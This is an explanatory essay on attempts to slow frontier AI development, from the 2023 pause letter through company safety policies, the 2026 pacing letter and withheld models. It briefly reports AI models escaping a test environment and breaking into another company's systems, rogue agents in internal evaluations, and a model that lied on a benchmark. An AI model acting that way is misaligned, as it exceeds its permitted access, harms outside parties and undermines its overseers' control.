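Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop companies from working towards more powerful models. He blamed a "race to the bottom". In Semafor's *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, he says his key goal was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, since many had feared being branded Luddites. He said this six months later, when the pause had plainly failed, so his account is not enough on its own. But the letter also requests many policies, including new regulators, audits and the tracking of large computing clusters, which is consistent with an aim wider than the pause.

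UNESCO cited the letter within days when it urged governments to adopt its AI ethics principles. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act responded publicly. They found parts of the letter alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention, and they called for a world summit. These are the letter's best-documented effects because UNESCO and the members of parliament named it themselves.

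The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* at the end of May. The statement says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed it, as did two co-founders of xAI and Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month so that he could speak freely about the dangers. They could sign easily because the statement contains no request, and a chief executive can regard extinction as a serious risk while training the next model. The statement still made the concern much harder to dismiss as a fringe view.

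The letter's influence on what governments did next is less certain. Altman and Marcus testified to the Senate in May, and in November the British government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Ian Hogarth, who had signed the letter, chaired the British taskforce that helped prepare for the summit. Six months after publication, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) claimed that the letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) is more measured and credits the letter with helping to make it normal to express deep fears about AI.

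Politicians had reasons besides the pause letter to pay attention to AI. ChatGPT had reached perhaps a hundred million people by January 2023, GPT-4 came out in March, and Hinton's resignation made headlines in May. Some kind of hearings would probably have happened without the letter. The letter probably influenced the public debate, but the evidence that it influenced any particular law or summit is mostly timing and personal connections.

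### The objections to a pause

Critics argued that a pause could make progress more abrupt. If developers stop only their largest training runs, factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods on smaller models. Developers then use these accumulated chips and methods, the "overhang", in the first run after the pause. Suppose a developer starts a new run every six months and training compute grows fivefold a year. Each run is then about 2.2 times as large as the one before. If the developer skips one, the next run is five times as large as the last one completed, and nobody has had a chance to study a model of intermediate size.

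OpenAI had used this argument in the same February 2023 statement that the signatories quoted. It preferred to develop AGI sooner, partly because a smaller overhang would make the later stages more gradual. Its later efforts to buy as many chips as possible seem inconsistent with that reasoning, since more chips make a larger jump possible.

In the example, though, the larger jump after the pause only brings the developer to the level it would have reached anyway, unless it spent its savings on more chips. The argument also depends on chips and ideas arriving at the old rate during the pause. Investors pay for chips because they expect to profit from new models, so a long halt would probably reduce orders. Some methods can only be shown to work in large runs, so researchers could not stockpile them. Developers could also agree to increase compute gradually afterwards. The objection is strongest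 against a short halt with a known end date and no rule for what comes next, which is close to what the signatories proposed. No frontier-wide pause has taken place, so there are no data on how large the jump would be.

Others thought six months was far too short. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky declined to sign because he believed that making such systems safe could take decades, and he wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt. The institute conceded in its FAQs that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but hoped that a pause would focus political will. It cited the biologists' moratorium, which had lasted about that long. But the biologists could use weakened bacteria and sealed laboratories when they resumed, and AI developers had no equivalent in 2023. Six months may also be more useful now than it was then. In Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls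 For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, a commentator named Nick says that a year's pause at the time of GPT-2 would have changed nothing, but that AI agents now speed up the best safety researchers so much that six extra months might be decisive. This would only hold if developers kept those agents running during a pause.

Another worry was that careful developers would stop while careless ones continued. The signatories had anticipated this by asking for a pause that covered all the important developers, with governments stepping in if necessary. The institute added that few companies could train at this scale and that six months was "not long enough for others to 'catch-up'". This was plausible in 2023, when even Google took until December to release a rival to GPT-4. But a company that stopped would still have had to trust its competitors to do the same, since nobody could inspect their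 data centres. The institute said it believed that the companies themselves would like a pause but kept training because of competition. If so, appealing to each company's conscience was unlikely to work. A version of the worry, that China would not stop, later became the main argument against limits on pace.

Some researchers who study AI's existing harms objected to the letter's whole framing. Its first footnote cites a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who publicly rejected this use of their work. Gebru thought the signatories were promoting a science-fiction scenario and neglecting harms already happening, such as discrimination and the exploitation of workers. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) reported that AI's critics disagreed with each other as well as with enthusiasts. The institute replied that the concerns were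 not mutually exclusive and that it had supported laws against present harms. The two camps did request some of the same policies, such as audits and liability, and the European Union's AI Act addresses both discrimination and catastrophic risk. The objection is stronger against a halt on new training alone, which would not have restricted any harmful use of existing systems.

### A prohibition on superintelligence

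The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The prohibition would have no fixed length, and the signatories did not say who would decide whether both conditions had been met.

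Unlike the 2023 letter, which concerned the next generation of models, the 2025 statement concerned a kind of system that did not yet exist, so a developer could go on training and deny that its next model would qualify. The definition is also unsettled. The statement describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while the institute's account of the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), requires only that it outperform all humans at "most" of them. A system could meet the looser definition well before the stricter one. Russell, who signed again, denied that the statement called for a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. That is a reasonable reading of the first condition, but not of the second, under which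 the public could refuse even a safe system.

The coalition was much broader than in 2023. Hinton and Bengio signed alongside Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Prince Harry. By July 2026 there were 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. None of the notable signatories Hardin lists runs a leading AI company.

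### Public opinion on the pace of AI

The institute released a poll of Americans with the statement. In it, 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation, and 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark summed this up as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The figures do not support that, because the other 95 per cent includes anyone who was unsure, and may include people who want their country to develop superintelligence first under some rules.

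Polls by organisations with less at stake also show support for slower development. In April 2023, 69 per cent of American adults told YouGov that they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In spring 2025, Gallup asked respondents to choose between keeping rules for safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing it as fast as possible with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. The Gallup question is more informative because it mentions a drawback, but only a vague one, with no reference to lost income, delayed medicines or a foreign rival in the lead. The polls show that most Americans would accept slower development, but not how much they would give up for it or whether it would change their votes. All of them predate the security incidents of summer 2026.

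### From a halt to the means of slowing down

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

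The signatories did not ask anyone to stop and named no model, date or duration. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want to be able to slow down at some point, with a third party's support (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

| Text | Request | Prominent signatories | Company backing |
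|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, March 2023 | Halt training beyond GPT-4 for at least six months | Bengio, Russell, Musk, Wozniak | No leading developer |
| Statement, May 2023 | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei | Chief executives signed by name |
| Statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold | Hinton, Bengio, Bannon, Rice | No leading developer |
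| Letter, July 2026 | Build tools for slowing development | Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | OpenAI and Anthropic |

Two of the DeepMind researchers who signed in 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Zachary Kenton, signed again in 2026, this time *Pacing the Frontier*. On the first day, akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 names in a saved copy of the letter, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324, including Ilya Sutskever, who now runs his own laboratory. Zvi reproduces a tally, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's. Senior researchers were much more likely to sign than employees overall. Zvi also noted that Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing.

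Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Meta declined to comment, and Google had not responded when Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) was published. OpenAI worded its endorsement carefully, saying that "at some point in the future" the world may need to pace AI and that it hopes to contribute to government-led work. Altman is not among the leading signatories on the letter's website, but he told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Because the letter addresses its request to others, endorsing it required little of either company. OpenAI did interrupt some training that summer, but Altman attributed this to the Hugging Face breach.

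The signatories disagreed about what they wanted the tools for, as The Decoder also reported in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. In their personal comments, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", and his colleague Micah Carroll thought an internationally coordinated slowdown might soon be urgent. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Another OpenAI employee signed while opposing any stop. Zvi thinks the wording was about as strong as it could be while still attracting these signatories. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the 2023 letter, called the wording "softpedaling" and objected that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean anything from security breaches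 to the end of humanity.

Both are probably right. People who work at these companies could sign because they did not have to agree on when to slow down or by how much. The change also addresses a weakness of the 2023 letter. Developers would have to trust their rivals to observe a halt that nobody could verify, and would be likely to argue about who had crossed a line that nobody could measure. Building the means of verification first makes sense if, as the employees believed, the most dangerous period is still ahead. But the tools alone would not make anyone train less, and the employees did not say what should trigger their use. If governments and companies wait to settle that until AI research is largely automated, they may have very little time.

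John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. That September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws made the same appeal in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), which called on the companies to work together. The employees had turned to the government because no company could slow down alone.

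## Safety commitments and policies that promise to stop

When employees of AI companies asked governments in July 2026 for the means to slow down, many of their employers had already promised to stop on their own under certain conditions. The companies had made some of these promises to governments and written others into their safety policies. Few of them concerned building a model, as opposed to testing, securing or releasing it.

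### Promises to governments

In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to:

- test their models for dangers such as weapons and cyberattack skills, with outside help (known as red-teaming)
- share information about risks with governments and one another
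- protect unreleased model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy and run
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
- report what their models can and cannot do
- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- apply AI to problems such as disease and climate change

A company could keep all eight promises while training a model of any size. The July signatories also applied them only to models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4, so the promises didn't cover a model that only matched GPT-4. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

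In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to define thresholds at which the risk from a model would become intolerable, and to explain how they would stay below them. If safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Of the three agreements that governments brokered, only this one includes a promise not to develop a model. However, each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had reached them.

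The signatories were to publish their policies by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined after Seoul, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies that December, so eight signatories still had none ten months after the deadline. Only eight of the twelve policies included conditions for halting development. Most of the companies that had promised not to develop a model in the extreme case had therefore not published how they would keep that promise. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Elon Musk's xAI met the deadline with a draft that consisted largely of placeholders, and published a fuller version six months late.

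On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single method of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). In the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), companies must fix any problem the auditor finds, but they do not promise to stop training until they have fixed it.

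CNA (2026) reported that the signatories met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December to set deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how it will monitor its models for unexpected access to other systems. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim" for the board committees to meet and review compliance. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but they may not see the auditor's findings.

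### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the first comprehensive check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and searched for evidence on all 16 companies up to 31 December 2024. A company earned a point only if its own published material showed it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

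| Company | Share of the 30 indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | 66.7% |
| IBM | 53.3% |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | 50.0% |
| Cohere | 43.3% |
| Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 36.7% |
| Apple | 13.3% |

The mean score was 53.3 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, had the six highest scores. The paper gives Adobe's score as 36.7 per cent, but its averages are correct only if Adobe scored 50. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

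Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, and only Anthropic described a programme for detecting insider threats. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws had the second-lowest average, 34.4 per cent. Some individual indicators scored even lower. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only they had tested for every kind of risk on the White House's list. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. The highest average, 92.2 per cent for marking AI-generated media, partly reflects automatic passes for companies that make no audio or image models.

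These scores measure published evidence of compliance, but only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security that published little about it would score badly. The scoring could also be lenient. Meta got the point for protecting children for working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

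The bigger difficulty is working out what the commitments caused. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies advertise capabilities anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish what they changed because of a commitment, which none of these companies had to do. OpenAI could therefore have scored 83 per cent whether the commitments changed a great deal there or nothing. None of the 30 indicators concerned training less, so even a perfect score would not have been evidence of restraint in development.

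### OpenAI's pledge of compute for alignment

OpenAI made a more measurable promise in July 2023, when it said it would dedicate 20 per cent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It announced a "superalignment" team for this work, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The commitment could have slowed capability work slightly, because chips used for alignment experiments cannot be used to train new products at the same time.

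OpenAI's pledge was smaller than it sounded because it covered 20 per cent of the compute the company had secured by July 2023, not of what it acquired later. If the company's compute tripled every year, the whole pledged amount would be less than 1 per cent of one year's supply by July 2026. OpenAI never published how it would measure the 20 per cent.

Even so, the team apparently did not get the promised compute. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its allocation never came near 20 per cent. Leike resigned that month and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then dissolved the team. In principle the four years run until July 2027, but OpenAI has published no figures that would show it keeping the pledge by other means. Although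 the pledge included a number, outsiders could not check it because only OpenAI knew how much compute the team received and the total against which the 20 per cent was measured.

### How a frontier safety policy works

A frontier safety policy is a company's published set of rules for what it will do as its models become dangerous. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. The basic form is a chain of if-then steps, and biological weapons are the easiest example to follow.

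1. The company defines a capability threshold. OpenAI's "High" level for biology, for instance, is a model that gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.
2. It evaluates its models against the threshold. Testers may compare how well people with and without the model plan a laboratory procedure. They should use the model at its best and without its usual refusals, or they will underestimate it.
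3. If a model reaches the threshold, the company applies a required safeguard, such as filters that block dangerous requests and stronger security against theft of the weights.
4. If the safeguard is not ready, the company stops. Depending on the policy, it may have to stop only the release or also further training.

Only the last step can directly delay or shrink a model, and it depends on all the others. A company can avoid stopping without breaking its promise by setting the threshold high, testing weakly, loosening the safeguard or reading the rule narrowly. There have been disputes about each of these.

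Testing can be weak without anyone intending it. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It had also promised a safety margin, a factor of six in scale, so that its tests would give warning well before a model reached the next danger level, but it found that nobody could predict capabilities well enough to establish one. By February 2026 it was writing that it had become difficult to rule out with confidence that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

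In February 2026 Google released an update to Gemini's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. Google's policy requires new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When Gallagher asked for them, Google pointed to its evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro, and added later that it had run further tests. A week afterwards it released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher reasonably infers from this release that the updated mode had been running on a new model all along.

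OpenAI classed its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity the same month. Critics said this should have triggered protections against the model misbehaving. OpenAI replied that the wording of its policy was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those protections only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

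xAI had the clearest rule and the clearest breach. Its policy of August 2025 barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, and argued that the rule did not apply to models made for coding. A numerical threshold made the breach easy to spot, but did not prevent it, because nobody outside xAI had the power to block the release.

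### The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The three policies compared here are Anthropic's version 3.4 (in force since July 2026), OpenAI's version 2 (from April 2025) and Google DeepMind's version 3.0 (from September 2025).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment |
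| If safeguards are missing | No unconditional duty to stop, but free to pause | No release at High; no further development at Critical | Conditions for halting release and development |
| If rivals are careless | Follows its stricter recommendations only when confident that rivals do too | May adjust its requirements | May not adopt its own protocols |

OpenAI has the firmest duty to stop on paper. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical, the level at which it creates a qualitatively new route to severe harm. OpenAI must halt development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate, but this duty applies only at this very high level. At High, where models already add significantly to existing dangers, OpenAI must secure the weights but may continue training. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*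 objects that the company does not specify how sure it must be that safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This objection seems fair for the High level. The duty to halt at Critical is harder to satisfy with weak safeguards, at least until OpenAI decides what counts as a strong one.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the most precisely defined. It applies if models could replace all of the company's research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI capabilities advance at twice the expected rate and automation is a plausible cause. METR found a 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's own capability index, which is close to that doubled rate. The comparison is loose because Anthropic's baseline is the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to research, and METR used a different period. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026)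 does not require the company to stop if it crosses the threshold. The company plans to respond with ambitious security research, complete logs of its AI development, more testing and externally reviewed reports.

All three companies have a competitor exception, which lets them relax their commitments if rivals go ahead without similar safeguards. OpenAI's has the narrowest trigger. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that it applies if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, publicly admit that it was adjusting its rules, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's exception is broader, since whether it adopts its own protocols may depend on whether the rest of the field adopts similar ones. Both companies can decide for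 themselves whether their exception applies.

### How Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first safety policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the containment levels biologists use. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the central promise was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. This was the strongest such promise from any leading developer.

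Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, kept the promise to stop but made the procedures more flexible. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the security standard for the third level so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the weights. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. The change may have been minor, as Anthropic said, since few organisations could stop such an insider. But the timing shows how a company that sets its own requirements can adjust them as a deadline approaches.

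In version 3.0 of its policy, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the unconditional pledge. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Just over five weeks later, in response to readers' questions, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, as it had been before it had a policy.

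Anthropic's main reason for not committing to stop unilaterally is that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

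Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said the threat of a ruinous stop had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had yielded to that pressure, but a rule that punishes a company for finding danger discourages honest testing. In his personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he adds that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In his view, people who thought the company had irrevocably bound itself had misread the policy.

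Gallagher, who works with the watchdog group The Midas Project, thinks the episode confirms a prediction that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht made in July 2024. They expected companies to discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs will not accept a safety rule that reduces their returns. Gallagher thinks the problem with the requirements was that they applied only to Anthropic, not that they were wrong. She also objects that Anthropic used a separate, much thinner document to comply with California's new safety law and left its detailed promises in the policy that nobody can enforce. OpenAI also published a separate framework for its legal duties in May 2026, and it describes some practices in its main policy as going beyond what the law requires (OpenAI, 2026).

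Other critics think if-then policies were a mistake from the start, because they took years of effort that could have gone into liability laws or limits on data centres, which would slow development without waiting for a test result. Defenders answer that governments were even less willing to adopt those measures. They also think a pause in 2023 would have prevented useful research on later models while reducing risk by almost nothing, so it is better to wait and pause when there is real danger.

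Karnofsky's point about honest testing is the strongest argument for the change, but the threat of a stop also gave Anthropic a reason to have its safeguards ready on time. The company calls that effect a past success of its policy and hopes to reproduce it with a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". By April 2026 it had met two of the goals. Anthropic's argument about careless rivals is harder to assess, because it could justify continuing at any level of danger as long as one competitor is worse. The promise had not stopped any of Anthropic's training runs when the company withdrew it, and Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses and the others go on, "has not yet arisen".

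### Why a lone promise gives way

An example with invented numbers shows the pressure to continue. Companies A and B have each trained a model past a danger threshold, and neither has the safeguard ready. Each can stop or continue. They compete for a market worth 10 units, which they split equally if they make the same choice. If only one continues, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. Each company that continues also causes an expected harm of 3 units to each of them, through accidents, lawsuits or worse.

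| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −2, B gets 6 |
| A continues | A gets 6, B gets −2 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

Suppose A has promised to stop regardless of what B does. B gets 6 if it continues and 5 if it stops, so it continues. A then gets −2, but would get −1 if it broke its promise, because stopping avoids 3 units of harm but gives up 4 units of the market. So both continue and get −1 each, although each would get 5 if both stopped.

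A will keep its promise if it thinks its own model would do it more than 4 units of harm. A company that expected catastrophe would stop even if the other continued, so two companies with identical policies may behave differently because they disagree about the danger. The table does not include harm to everyone else. A fine of more than 1 unit for continuing would make stopping the better choice for each company, whatever the other did.

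Now suppose A promises to stop only as long as B does. B gets 5 if it stops and −1 if it continues, because A would then continue too, so B should stop. This works only if each can see what the other is doing, because each could still gain 1 by cheating in secret.

How quickly they must catch a cheat depends on how long the race will last. Let the payoffs repeat every quarter, let p be the chance that the race is still open a quarter later, and let n be the number of quarters before a company notices that its rival has cheated. A cheat gets 6 instead of 5 until then, and −1 instead of 5 afterwards. Adding up the expected payoffs, honesty is better when

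5 ≥ 6 − 7pⁿ, that is, when pⁿ ≥ 1/7

If p is 0.8, the agreement survives even if detection takes eight quarters. If p is 0.5, detection can take at most two quarters, and if p is 0.3, only one. The lower values apply to companies that think AI will soon do AI research on its own and that whoever gets there first will stay ahead. These companies need checks that work within weeks or months, the sort of tool the employees asked for in July 2026.

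Competitor exceptions resemble the conditional promise, but they lack the verification and coordination that make it work. No company can inspect another's training runs, and each decides alone whether its rival's safeguards are comparable. Two companies can also both continue while each waits for the other to stop, because continuing is the best response to a rival that continues. Somebody has to get them to stop at the same time. With five or six developers, a single one that refuses to stop can release all the others from their promises.

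### What the policies changed

The policies led companies to add safeguards at named thresholds. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons, so it applied the protections its policy required for that threshold. These protections include classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers for weapons content), special access rules for trusted users and stronger security for the weights. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve the protections. Its researchers had reported that an early version of the classifiers raised the compute needed to run a model by almost a quarter. OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology as a precaution.

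These policies are good candidates for binding limits. Anthropic might have built some filters anyway to protect its reputation, but the policy set a date by which they had to work, and the company did not delay its testing or safeguards past that release. The policies also produced new information, such as the sabotage risk report that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 after finding it hard to rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later made safety frameworks like these a legal requirement.

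There is no public record of a capability threshold stopping a training run before August 2026. Companies do not publish their training schedules, so a short halt could have gone unnoticed, but a developer that had stopped under its own policy would have had strong reason to publicize it. Anthropic's remark that no developer had yet paused while others continued also suggests that no such halt occurred. The policies may have worked, with safeguards always ready in time. That explanation fits Claude Opus 4 reasonably well, but it fits OpenAI's and xAI's disputed releases much less well, because those companies argued that the rule did not apply.

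OpenAI came closest to the final step. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused some of its work on the model.

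## Models finished but held back from release

OpenAI began offering Astra to customers on 3 September 2026, four weeks after the warning, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Since 2019, developers have handled worrying models in similar ways, by finishing them and then delaying their release or choosing who may use them. The public hears more about these decisions than about most other kinds of restraint, but the developer keeps the model throughout.

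### What a developer can do with a withheld model

Staff can use a withheld model to write code and run experiments for its successor. This matters more each year. Claude now writes more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Researchers can also use the model to produce or grade training examples for other models, or train it further and release the result under a new name. Withholding the model may also free some computing power for research, because the company doesn't have to run it for millions of users.

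Withholding a model may also slow the field. The company loses revenue and user feedback, and its rivals don't learn what is now possible. The effect on rivals is probably the best argument that withholding slows the field, since a successful public model shows competitors and investors what is worth building.

Holding a model back from release does little to prevent harm it causes during the company's own tests. Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* reports that an internal research model OpenAI never meant to release played the main part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* notes that OpenAI's incidents with rogue agents had come largely from internal evaluations rather than from customers.

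### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions, which had about 117 million parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in the largest. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to produce spam and fake news cheaply. To demonstrate the danger, it had trained a version that wrote endless positive or negative product reviews. It let selected journalists try the full model before its release. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, watching for misuse at each stage, and released the full model on 5 November.

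By then other people had published equivalents. OpenAI had described its methods, and in August two researchers from Brown University released a copy of the full model, which had cost them about $50,000 in cloud computing. Anyone could therefore download an equivalent during the last two and a half months that OpenAI withheld its own model. Salesforce released a slightly larger language model in September.

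In November OpenAI reported that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". That alone can't show whether the hold worked, since a successful hold would also produce no misuse. But the feared wave of misuse did not follow the full release either, probably because GPT-2's text became incoherent after a few paragraphs and people could already write spam cheaply. Machine-written spam became a serious nuisance a few years later, after ChatGPT appeared, so OpenAI was right about where the technology was going but too early in its concern about GPT-2.

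GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, had 117 times as many parameters, so holding back GPT-2 did not lead OpenAI to build a smaller model. OpenAI did change how it gave people access. It never published GPT-3's weights and instead sold access through its own servers, which let it cut off abusive users and earn revenue.

### The first Claude and GPT-4

Anthropic finished training its first Claude in the summer of 2022. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Dario Amodei held it back because he worried about the consequences and did not want to set off a race to build bigger systems. Anthropic continued safety testing and later let a few partner companies try the model privately. About three months after Amodei's decision, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and the race began anyway. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

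Anthropic's delay of Claude is the clearest case of a hold that failed because a rival did not wait. TIME thinks the delay likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars, though that assumes Claude would have succeeded as ChatGPT did. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a "research preview" and was surprised by the response, so Anthropic can hardly have known how much it was giving up. With 50 people, Anthropic would also have struggled to serve millions of users. Amodei told TIME that he suspected the decision was right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

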